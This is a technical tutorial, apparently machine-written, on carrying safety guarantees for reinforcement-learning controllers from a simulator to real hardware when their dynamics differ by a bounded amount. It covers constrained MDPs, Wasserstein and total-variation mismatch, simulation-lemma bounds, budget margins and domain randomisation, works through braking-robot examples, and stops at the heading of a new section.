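# Transferring controllers safely between systems whose dynamics differ by a bounded amount

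## What does it mean to transfer a controller together with its safety guarantee?

Engineers usually design a controller on a simulator or a simplified set of equations, because a crash there damages nothing and a computer can run thousands of trials at once. Then they copy it onto the hardware. The system they design on is the source system, and the system the controller will run on is the target system. The two never behave quite alike. For example, the real battery may be heavier than the modeled one, or the real floor may have less grip.

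Transferring a controller together with its safety guarantee means deriving a statement about its safety on the target system from the guarantee on the source system and a bound on how much the two systems' dynamics differ. The controller is easy to copy, but the guarantee is harder to transfer because it concerns the source. It may be a bound on expected collisions or a proof that the robot never enters some region, either of which control theorists call a certificate. In zero-shot transfer, the strictest version, the controller has to be safe on the target without any earlier interaction with it.

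### A robot that brakes too late

A small wheeled robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second. In the simulator it weighs 1.0 kg. Its controller reads the robot's speed and distance from the wall ten times a second, and brakes with a force of 2 newtons once the wall is 270 mm away. The simulated robot slows at 2 m/s² and stops after half a second, 20 mm short of the wall.

The real robot weighs 1.1 kg, and its tyres slip a little, so only 1.98 newtons of braking force reach the floor. It slows at 1.8 m/s². It needs 278 mm to stop but has only 270 mm, so it hits the wall at about 0.17 m/s.

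The state is the robot's distance to the wall and its speed, and the action is the braking force. The policy is the rule that chooses an action from the current state, possibly at random. The robot and its policy together form the closed loop. Safety is a property of the closed loop, since the same policy is harmless on one robot and causes a collision on the other. The dynamics are described by a transition kernel $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$, the probability distribution of the next state given the current state $s$ and action $a$. For a perfectly predictable robot, the kernel puts all its probability on one next state. Patches of dust on the floor would spread it out.

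### Two lines of work

Control theory approached the problem through robust control. Its classical methods, of which H-infinity control is the best known, look for one controller that works well enough on every model in a family. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) distinguishes this from the narrower question it studies, which is how much performance one loses by computing the best policy for a single approximate model and running it on the true system. Control theory also supplies the most rigorous safety tools, but *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds the qualification that this rigour holds under the modelled dynamics.

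Roboticists used reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error, before they had guarantees that its policies would transfer safely. It needs many failures to learn from, so they train in simulation. They usually address the gap to reality with domain randomisation, training the policy across many simulated versions of the system with different physical parameters. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) randomised contact friction and errors in the estimated centre of mass for a humanoid robot, and drag, thrust and command delays for a small drone. According to Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, earlier work on safe transfer assumed that the safety-relevant dynamics stay the same on the target, an assumption that fails for the braking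 robot. Randomisation alone does not close the gap. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Those trained with plain domain randomisation met their safety constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the hardware.

### Cost, budget and three kinds of guarantee

Safe reinforcement learning mostly works with the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel $p$, a distribution $\rho$ of starting states, a reward for doing the task, a safety cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ that the policy incurs at each step, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a budget $d$. The discount factor makes a cost $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as a cost now. The cost value of a state is the expected discounted safety cost from that state onwards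 under policy $\pi$:

$$V_c^{p,\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The average of $V_c^{p,\pi}$ over the starting states is $C_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[V_c^{p,\pi}(s)]$, and the policy counts as safe on the system with kernel $p$ when $C_p(\pi)\le d$. The designer looks for the safe policy with the highest expected reward. Because cost and reward are kept separate, high reward cannot offset a collision.

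Suppose the robot's cost is 0 when it is at least 20 mm from the wall and rises linearly to 1 at contact, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 1. In simulation the robot stops 20 mm from the wall, so its total cost is 0. The real robot is 14 mm from the wall at the fourth step, which gives a cost of 0.3. If it then stays pressed against the wall, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step from the fifth on. Its discounted total is about 6.1 out of a possible 10, so the same policy that incurs no cost on the source system exceeds the budget about sixfold on the target.

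A budget on expected cost is only one definition of "safe". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations, three of which behave differently enough under transfer to need separate treatment.

The expected-cost guarantee is the one just given, $C_p(\pi)\le d$. It bounds the average cost, so a controller can satisfy it despite rare disastrous runs if its ordinary runs incur little or no cost.

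A probabilistic guarantee fixes a horizon of $T$ steps and a set of safe states $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$, and bounds the chance of ever leaving that set:

$$\mathbb{P}_{p,\pi}\big(s_t\notin\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for some}\ t\le T\big)\le\delta.$$

Under a hard guarantee, the state stays in the safe set at every step with probability 1. If the real system can experience arbitrarily large disturbances, however improbable, usually no policy can meet this guarantee. Control theorists prove hard guarantees with barrier functions and tubes, which need their own treatment of mismatch. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses a control-and-robotics survey that makes a similar division into soft, probabilistic and hard constraints.

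Treating an expected cost as a probability can be badly wrong. Suppose one robot touches the wall for a single step in every run, while another touches it in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for a hundred steps. Both average one step of contact per run, but the probability of contact during a run is 100% for the first robot and 1% for the second.

The implication does run in one direction. Charge 1 for each unsafe step and do not discount: the probability of any violation is then at most the expected number of violations, so an expected count below 0.01 forces the probability below 1%. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to treat the expected-cost form as a stricter stand-in for the probabilistic one. Discounting weakens the link, because a late violation hardly registers in the sum. Mestres and colleagues work out by how much. Their constraint spreads $\delta$ evenly over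 the steps from 0 to $T$, so that each step has an allowance of $\delta/(T+1)$ expected violations, and it discounts the allowance at the same rate as the violations. Write $U_t$ for 1 if the state is unsafe at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The constraint is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t U_t\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t.$$

Without discounting, the right-hand side is $\delta$ and the probability of any violation is at most $\delta$. With discounting, the constraint guarantees only that the probability is at most $\delta\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

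$$\kappa(\gamma)=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

The humanoid makes 500 decisions in a ten-second episode. Over 500 steps, an intended probability of 1% becomes 1.3% with a discount factor of 0.999, and about 30% with 0.99, a common choice. The humanoid was still trained with a discounted cost because penalizing the probability directly tended to stall learning. So even before transfer, a policy can have a different kind of guarantee from the one its user wanted.

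### How far apart are two systems?

Model mismatch is the distance between the source kernel $\hat p$ and the target kernel $p^\star$ at the same state and action. For example, one step after the robot begins to brake, the simulated robot has moved 90 mm and the real one 91 mm. If we consider only position and there is no randomness, the two next-state distributions are point masses 1 mm apart.

The mismatch is measured one step after both robots start from the same state. If both keep braking, the gap between them grows to 4 mm after two steps, 9 mm after three and 16 mm after four. The mismatch does not include this growth, so a theorem has to account for it.

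The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{j}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim j}\big[\|x-y\|\big],$$

where $j$ ranges over all joint distributions with $P$ and $Q$ as their marginals, that is, over all plans for moving the mass. Here there is only one plan, which shifts everything by 1 mm, so the distance is 1 mm. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to one event:

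$$TV(P,Q)=\sup_{A}|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The event $A$ that the robot has moved exactly 90 mm has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 on the floor, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. It would also be 1 if the real robot had ended up in the next room. As *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) notes, any two point masses are at distance 1 unless they coincide.

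Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with a system that shifts its state up or down at random by an amount $c_1$ and a model that shifts it by $c_2$. The Wasserstein distance between them is $|c_1-c_2|$, while total variation stays at 1 whenever the two sets of possible outcomes do not overlap. Wasserstein distance accounts for the geometry of the state space, which *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives as the main reason for using it to compare dynamics.

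Total variation is still useful. If the floor adds some randomness, so that each robot's next position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the two curves overlap almost entirely. Total variation then falls from 1 to about 0.08, while the Wasserstein distance is still 1 mm. Now consider a real robot that behaves exactly like the simulated one, without the added randomness, except that it skids a full metre further once in a thousand steps. The Wasserstein distance is again 1 mm, because the skid adds a thousandth of a metre on average, but total variation is 0.001. This is a thousandth of its value for a steady 1 mm error, and the difference between the two kinds of error matters to somebody standing beside the robot.

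Wasserstein distance also takes its units from the state. The real robot differs from the simulated one by 1 mm in position and by 20 mm/s in speed. To combine these differences into a single number, someone has to decide how many millimetres of position error should count the same as 1 mm/s of speed error. There is no correct choice, but every constant that follows depends on it.

Two kernels differ by different amounts at different states and actions. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the worst case, the largest Wasserstein distance over all pairs:

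$$\sup_{s,a}\,W\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

A less strict alternative is to average the distance over the policy's occupancy, which is the discounted share of time it spends at each state and action. For example, a simulator's errors in modeling high-speed collisions matter little for a policy that never drives fast.

### From a distance to a cost

The Lipschitz constant of the safety cost converts a mismatch in millimetres into a bound on the change in that cost. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input; for $f(x)=3x$ it is 3. The robot's safety cost rises from 0 to 1 over 20 mm, so its constant is 0.05 per millimetre, and moving the robot 1 mm closer to the wall adds at most 0.05 to the cost at that step. A cost that jumped from 0 to 1 at contact would have no finite constant. If a function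 has Lipschitz constant $L$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between them.

Results on expected cost then take the form

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\ \le\ C_{\hat p}(\pi)\ +\ K\times\text{mismatch}.$$

Cost on the target is at most cost on the source plus a constant $K$ times the mismatch. As and colleagues prove a version in which $K=\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ and the mismatch is the Wasserstein distance averaged over the policy's occupancy on the source. $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost value on the target, which limits how fast the discounted future cost can change with the state. It can be far larger than the Lipschitz constant of the one-step cost. For the braking robot, a few millimetres can determine whether it stands clear of the wall or leans on it indefinitely, and a one-step error of 1 mm and 20 mm/s raised the cost by 6.1.

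The designer uses the inequality to leave a margin, requiring a source cost of at most $d-K\times\text{mismatch}$ instead of $d$. A small example from As and colleagues shows what can happen without one. From the start, the system moves either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that gives neither. A bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality (their example allows any small gap; this version uses 0.01). A cautious action does so with probability 0.50 in the simulators and 0.51 in reality. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a budget of 50.49, the bold action exactly meets the constraint in simulation, and training selects it because it earns more reward. In reality, its safety cost is 51.48, which exceeds the budget. Randomising over the simulators cannot help, because their probabilities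 are all too low by the same amount.

The excess is 0.99, which equals the inequality's extra term for this example, so no smaller constant would have covered this case. A designer who had reserved that amount would have had to choose the cautious action, whose real cost of 50.49 exactly meets the budget.

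## How much can the expected safety cost rise when the dynamics change?

The bound of the form $K\times\text{mismatch}$ follows from an identity and an inequality. The identity splits the cost difference between two systems into single-step differences, and the inequality limits each of these to a Lipschitz constant times a Wasserstein distance. Because the identity is exact, if the bound is far too large, the excess comes from the inequality or a later simplification.

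### The value-difference identity

Imagine a run that starts on the source system and switches to the target partway through. The first $k$ transitions follow the source kernel $\hat p$, all later ones follow the target kernel $p^\star$, and the policy $\pi$ stays the same throughout. Let $H_k$ be the expected discounted safety cost of such a run. $H_0$ is the target cost $C_{p^\star}(\pi)$, since the switch comes before the first transition. As $k$ grows, $H_k$ approaches the source cost $C_{\hat p}(\pi)$, because discounting shrinks everything that happens after the switch. So the gap between the two costs is the sum of the changes that come from delaying the switch one step at a time:

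$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big(H_k-H_{k+1}\big).$$

A run that switches after $k$ transitions and a run that switches after $k+1$ have the same history up to the state $s_k$ and the action $a_k$. The next transition comes from the target kernel in one run and from the source kernel in the other. After that, both runs continue on the target, where the expected cost from a state $s'$ onwards is the target's cost value, written $V^\star(s')$ for short. Define the one-step difference

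$$g(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\star(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\star(s')\big].$$

The function $g(s,a)$ measures how much the expected future safety cost rises when the real dynamics, instead of the simulated ones, generate a single step. Since this cost starts accruing $k+1$ steps into the run, $H_k-H_{k+1}$ equals $\gamma^{k+1}$ times the average of $g(s_k,a_k)$ over runs on the source.

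The occupancy of the policy on the source is $d_{\hat p,\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{P}(s_k=s,\,a_k=a)$, where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Summing over $k$ then gives

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\hat p,\pi}}\big[g(s,a)\big].$$

This identity is the "telescoping lemma" used by As and colleagues. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the bounds that follow from it simulation lemmas, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the original one to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The identity holds for any policy and any amount of mismatch, even if the cost isn't smooth.

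We can check the identity on the braking robot. In the simulator, the robot stops 20 mm from the wall and stays there at no cost. Suppose the real floor slopes slightly, so that the parked robot creeps 1 mm closer at every step until it touches the wall 20 steps later. Its cost rises by 0.05 per step to 1 and stays at 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted total is 3.95. The identity gives the same number. The simulated robot spends all its time at 20 mm, so only that state has any occupancy and the identity needs a single comparison. On the real floor, the cost value is 3.95 at 20 mm and 4.39 at 19 mm. One step of creep therefore raises the discounted future cost by 0.44, and multiplying by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=9$ gives 3.95.

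### From one-step differences to a distance

To use the identity directly, the designer would have to know $V^\star$, the cost value on a system that nobody has run yet. The Lipschitz constant replaces it. Take any plan $j$ for moving the probability mass of a distribution $P$ onto a distribution $Q$, and any function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim j}\big[f(x)-f(y)\big]\le L\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim j}\big[\|x-y\|\big].$$

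This holds for every plan, including the optimal one, so we can replace the right-hand side with $L\,W(P,Q)$. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the converse, that the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference between averages under $P$ and $Q$ over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) derives the same inequality from the duality in two lines.

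Applied to $g$, the inequality gives $|g(s,a)|\le L^\star\,W(\hat p,p^\star)(s,a)$, where $L^\star$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V^\star$ and $W(\hat p,p^\star)(s,a)$ is the mismatch at that state and action. Substituting this into the identity yields the central bound:

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\hat p}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L^\star}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\hat p,\pi}}\big[W(\hat p,p^\star)(s,a)\big].$$

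Lemma 4.1 in SPiDR is this inequality averaged over a family of randomised simulators. The inequality holds for each simulator, so it also holds for the average.

The proof bounds the gap in both directions, so the target cost also can't fall below the source cost by more than the same amount. The bound can therefore be used to reject policies. If the source cost exceeds the budget by more than the extra term, the policy is certainly unsafe on the target.

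The Lipschitz constant and the Wasserstein distance must use the same measure of distance between states. The Lipschitz assumption in the paper by As and colleagues uses the 1-norm, which adds up the changes in all coordinates, but their Wasserstein distance uses Euclidean distance. For a state with $n$ coordinates, the 1-norm can be up to $\sqrt n$ times the Euclidean distance. Someone who measured the two quantities as defined would therefore need an extra factor of up to $\sqrt n$, which is 6 for a robot whose state has 36 numbers. Measuring both in the same norm removes the need for this factor.

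Improving on the bound of $L$ times $W$ requires more information about the cost value. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) shows that the largest one-step error over all value functions with Lipschitz constant at most $C$ is exactly $C$ times the Wasserstein distance. In practice the bound is often loose because the real cost value isn't the function that produces the largest error. It may be steep near the wall and flat elsewhere, while the simulator's errors occur mostly where it is flat. Errors of opposite sign also cancel in the identity, whereas the bound adds up their sizes.

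### Whose cost value, and whose occupancy?

The central bound combines the cost value in the target system with the policy's occupancy in the source system. A designer can estimate the occupancy by running the policy in the simulator, but $L^\star$ depends on the target system, whose dynamics are unknown.

Starting the imaginary run on the target and switching to the source exchanges the roles. With $\hat V$ for the source's cost value, the identity becomes

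$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{p^\star,\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat V(s')\big]\Big].$$

*MoMA* (2024), a paper on learning policies from recorded data, states the identity in this version. The designer can now compute the cost value and its Lipschitz constant $\hat L$ from the simulator, but the occupancy describes where the policy goes on the real system. A uniform bound on the mismatch removes that unknown. If the Wasserstein distance is at most $w$ at every state and action, its average is at most $w$ under any occupancy whatever, and

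$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\hat p}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma \hat L}{1-\gamma}\,w.$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side except $w$ comes from the source system. As and colleagues assume a single Lipschitz constant that covers the real system and all the simulated ones, so they don't have to choose which system to take it from. That is enough for a proof, but a designer who needs a value for the constant has to choose.

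The creeping robot shows how much the uniform bound can overestimate the increase. Suppose the robot is at rest and only its distance from the wall varies. In the simulator a parked robot never moves, so standing 1 mm closer adds 0.05 to the safety cost at every step forever. After discounting, this totals 0.5, so $\hat L=0.5$ per millimetre. The mismatch is at most 1 mm, which gives a uniform bound of $9\times0.5\times1=4.5$, while the true increase is 3.95. The bound is too high because it assumes the robot creeps forever, but the real robot stops when it reaches the wall. It spends 88% of its discounted time creeping, and weighting the mismatch by that share lowers the bound to exactly the true increase.

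Since $\hat V$ is computable, the designer may not need a Lipschitz constant. Zhou and colleagues define a second measure of mismatch, the largest difference between the averages of one particular function under the two kernels. When that function is the cost value, this measure never exceeds the Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance, and it can be much smaller because it ignores errors that don't affect the average cost value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a system with a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next state badly but still gives the correct value for every policy.

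They also show how recorded data can be used in place of the unknown occupancy. If the data cover the policy's behaviour well enough that its occupancy is nowhere more than $\kappa$ times the data's density, then $\kappa$ times the average mismatch on the data can replace the average under the policy. The bound of Dann and colleagues has the form $\gamma\hat L\kappa\times\text{mismatch}$, which still includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ implicitly through $\kappa$. Their occupancy sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1, so $\kappa$ must be at least that large.

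Several related results have the same structure. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound with the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for the lowest cost achievable on each system, where the policies on the two systems may differ. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats deterministic dynamics and follows the two trajectories as they separate. Its bound multiplies $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and the one-step error by a constant that replaces $L$ and depends on how steeply the reward, the dynamics and the policy can change.

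Both papers also allow for errors in the cost or reward function. If the source's cost is off by at most $\eta$ at each state and action, the bound increases by $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. For example, a simulated contact sensor that reads up to 0.01 too low adds at most 0.1 to the bound when $\gamma=0.9$.

### A bound without a Lipschitz constant

Some cost values have no useful Lipschitz constant, for instance when a robot's future depends on which side of a ledge it lands on. Total variation distance handles these cases. If a function takes values between 0 and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $M$ times their total variation distance, however abruptly the function jumps. A cost of at most $c_{\max}$ per step gives a cost value between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the total variation distance between the kernels is at most $\delta$ at every state and action, the identity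 gives

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\hat p}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Published versions of the bound differ by a factor of 2 because many papers measure the mismatch by the $L_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities and is twice the total variation distance. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), for example, uses the $L_1$ distance and has a 2 in the denominator, so its bound agrees with the one above. Multiplying the $L_1$ distance by the largest cost value, as in a direct application of Hölder's inequality, makes the bound twice as large as necessary. Subtracting half the maximum from the cost value first removes the extra factor, because a constant shift doesn't change any difference between averages.

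The total variation bound suits errors that are large but rare. For example, the robot that skids a metre once in a thousand steps has a total variation mismatch of 0.001. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the skids can add at most 0.09 to the expected cost, even if every skid leaves the robot stuck against the wall. The robot's source cost is 0 and its budget is 1, so it is safe in expectation.

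The bound is useless for the creeping robot. Its steady 1 mm error gives a total variation distance of 1, so the bound allows the expected safety cost to rise by 90, even though the total cost can't exceed 10.

A bound on total variation can also transfer a probabilistic guarantee. If each run ends at its first violation, with an undiscounted cost of 1, the cost value is the probability of a future violation and never exceeds 1. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states the simulation lemma for runs of fixed length, where the one-step differences add up. Over $T$ transitions, the probability of a violation therefore rises by at most $T\delta$. For the humanoid with 500 decisions per episode, guaranteeing an increase of at most one percentage point would require a mismatch of at most 0.00002 at every step, which few simulators of a walking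 robot could achieve.

### The three-state example in full

All these quantities are easy to compute for As and colleagues' system, which has a bold and a cautious action. A larger error of $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ make the bounds easier to compare.

The states are 0, 1 and 2. Every run starts in state 0, which has no safety cost, then moves to state 1 or state 2 on the first step and stays there forever. State 1 gives reward but has a safety cost of 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted cost of staying in state 1 is $1/(1-\gamma)=10$ measured on arrival, or $0.9\times 10=9$ measured from the start, one step earlier.

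In the simulator, the bold action leads to state 1 with probability 0.55 and the cautious action with probability 0.50. On the target, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. Multiplying by 9 gives the expected costs:

| Action | Cost in simulation | Cost on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| Cautious | 4.50 | 4.95 |

With a budget of 4.95, training again picks the bold action, which exceeds the budget by 0.45 on the target.

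To evaluate the central bound, start with the mismatch. In state 0, the two kernels disagree about 0.05 of the probability, which has to move from state 2 to state 1, a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05. In states 1 and 2 the kernels agree. The run spends only its first step in state 0, so that state's occupancy is $1-\gamma=0.1$, and the average mismatch is 0.005. The cost value drops from 10 in state 1 to 0 in state 2, and no other pair of states gives a steeper slope, so $L^\star=10$. The bound is

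$$\frac{\gamma L^\star}{1-\gamma}\times0.005=\frac{0.9\times10}{0.1}\times0.005=0.45,$$

which is exactly the true gap. Nothing gets lost here because the misplaced probability moves between the two states where the cost value is steepest, and always in the harmful direction.

If the designer knows only that the mismatch is at most 0.05 everywhere, the same formula gives $90\times0.05=4.5$. The total variation bound is also $0.9\times0.05/0.01=4.5$. Both are ten times too large because they allow for an error at every step, while the simulator is wrong only at the first. Either one limits the target cost of the bold action to 9.45, which is uninformative because the cost from the starting state can't exceed 9 anyway.

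### Lowering the budget

The designer lowers the simulation budget by a margin $m$, which is large enough if it bounds the gap between source and target cost.

In the example, $m=0.45$ lowers the budget from 4.95 to 4.50. This rules out the bold action, which costs 4.95 in simulation, but still allows the cautious action, which costs exactly 4.50. A policy that chooses the bold action with probability $q$ and the cautious action otherwise costs $4.50+0.45q$ in simulation, so it meets the lowered budget only if $q=0$. On the target, the same policy costs $4.95+0.45q$ against a budget of 4.95, so $q=0$ is the only safe choice there too.

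With a smaller margin of $m=0.30$, the simulation budget is 4.65 and training settles on $q=1/3$, which costs 5.10 on the target and exceeds the budget there. A much larger margin can rule out every policy. Using the worst-case bound of 4.5 as the margin would leave a simulation budget of 0.45, and even the lowest-cost policy costs ten times that. The designer would conclude that no safe policy exists, although the cautious action is safe. Even the right margin lowers expected reward on the target, where the cautious action earns 4.95 and the bold one would have earned 5.40.

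Because the occupancy depends on the policy, a margin computed for one policy may be too small for the policy that training returns. This doesn't happen in the three-state system, where every policy spends one step in state 0 and has the same average mismatch. In general, the designer must either use a margin that covers every policy under consideration or add the mismatch as an extra cost during training, as SPiDR does. Dann and colleagues show that finding the worst policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, with the real system's dynamics and the Wasserstein mismatch as the reward at each step. The largest total reward any policy can achieve, multiplied by $\gamma\hat L$, bounds the gap for every policy.

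Lowering the budget can also rule out good policies. If $m$ bounds the change in cost for every policy, then a policy whose target cost is at most $d-2m$ has a source cost of at most $d-m$, so it is still allowed. A policy whose target cost is between $d-2m$ and $d$ is also safe on the target, but it may be excluded. The guarantee is therefore most useful when some policy's cost is well below the budget.

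Saldi (2018) encountered the same difficulty in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* when replacing a continuous system with a finite grid of states. Earlier work had shown that the best achievable cost on the grid approaches that of the original system as the grid gets finer, but not that the policies computed on the grid satisfy the original system's constraints. Saldi assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

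If no policy meets the lowered budget, the designer can deploy the one with the lowest safety cost in simulation, but without a guarantee that it meets the original budget on the target. A short argument about rewards in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) also applies to costs, and it shows that this policy's target cost is at most $2m$ above the lowest achievable there. The factor of two arises because the simulated cost can be off by up to $m$ for both the chosen policy and the policy that is best on the target.

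### Why safety in every simulator is not enough

Domain randomisation replaces the single simulator with many, and it can fail in two ways. One is that a policy can meet the safety budget on average while exceeding it in some of the simulators. Suppose the bold action leads to state 1 with probability 0.45 in half the simulators and 0.65 in the other half. The average cost is 4.95, which meets the budget. If the real system behaves like the second half, the cost is 5.85, even though the training set contained the real system. Requiring the policy to be safe in every simulator separately would have prevented this.

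That stricter requirement doesn't prevent the other failure. Suppose three simulators give probabilities of 0.51, 0.53 and 0.55. The bold action costs 4.59, 4.77 and 4.95, so it is safe in each of them. Although the simulators vary, all of their probabilities are below the target's 0.60, where the action costs 5.40 and is unsafe.

The averaged bound accounts for the missing cost. The mean cost over the three simulators is 4.77. Their mismatches with the target are 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05, which average 0.07. Multiplying this average by the occupancy of 0.1 and by 90 gives 0.63, so the bound is $4.77+0.63=5.40$. But the designer can't determine the mismatch from the three simulators alone and has to get it from another source.

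The underestimate also occurs outside constructed examples. In simulation, As and colleagues trained policies in one set of environments and measured how much the safety cost rose in altered ones. Plain domain randomisation underestimated the cost compared with SPiDR in all of their tasks.

### How tight is the simulation lemma?

The total variation bound grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that matter. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a mismatch of 5%, the bound allows the cost to rise by 495, even though the system can generate a cost of at most 100. The bound is therefore loose, and Lobel and Parr identified why.

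The usual proof lets the kernels misplace a fresh share $\delta$ of the probability at every step. With $\delta=0.05$, it has misplaced all of the probability after 20 steps and twice as much as exists after 40. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap, the part of the probability that the two systems still place on the same states. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of it, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. After 20 steps that is still 36%, and it never becomes negative. Costs can differ only on the rest. Summing over all steps, and writing their result for costs and total variation distance, gives

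$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}-\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}\;=\;\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

The classical bound is larger by a factor of $1+\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The table compares the two for a cost of at most 1 per step.

| Discount factor | Largest possible cost | Mismatch $\delta$ | Classical bound | Lobel and Parr |
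|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.50 | 3.10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

A two-state system attains these numbers, so no proof can give smaller ones from the same information. The system is an example from Lobel and Parr, translated here into safety costs. A robot is either clear of the wall, at no cost, or stuck against it, at a cost of 1 per step. It stays clear forever in the source system, but in the target system it gets stuck with probability $\delta$ at each step and never comes free. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, its expected cost rises from 0 to 3.10, which matches the entry in the table.

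The improvement matters less for safety than it appears to from the table. It is largest when the mismatch is big compared with $1-\gamma$, but there even the tight bound permits an increase that would use up most safety budgets. For small mismatches, Lobel and Parr show that the classical formula is already the best possible linear approximation. At $\gamma=0.99$, a simulator that misplaces 0.1% of the transition probability can underestimate the expected cost by 9 out of a possible 100, and no better analysis can lower that figure because the bound is tight.

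More information about the particular systems does help. In the three-state example, the tight bound is 3.10 and the true gap is 0.45. Reserving 3.10 would leave a simulation budget of 1.85, which no policy can meet. Knowing that the mismatch occurs only at the first step lowers the bound to the true gap.

A Lipschitz constant is another kind of extra information, since it limits how much a small displacement can raise the expected cost. The Wasserstein bound shows only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but $L$ may contain a second. For example, the parked robot's cost at each step rises by 0.05 per millimetre of displacement, and multiplying that slope by the effective horizon of 10 gives $\hat L = 0.5$.

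## When is the future safety cost Lipschitz, and how large is the constant?

The parked robot's cost value has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 per millimetre because two robots parked 1 mm apart stay 1 mm apart. The constant is smaller for closed loops that pull nearby states together and larger, sometimes infinite, for those that drive them apart.

### A sufficient condition

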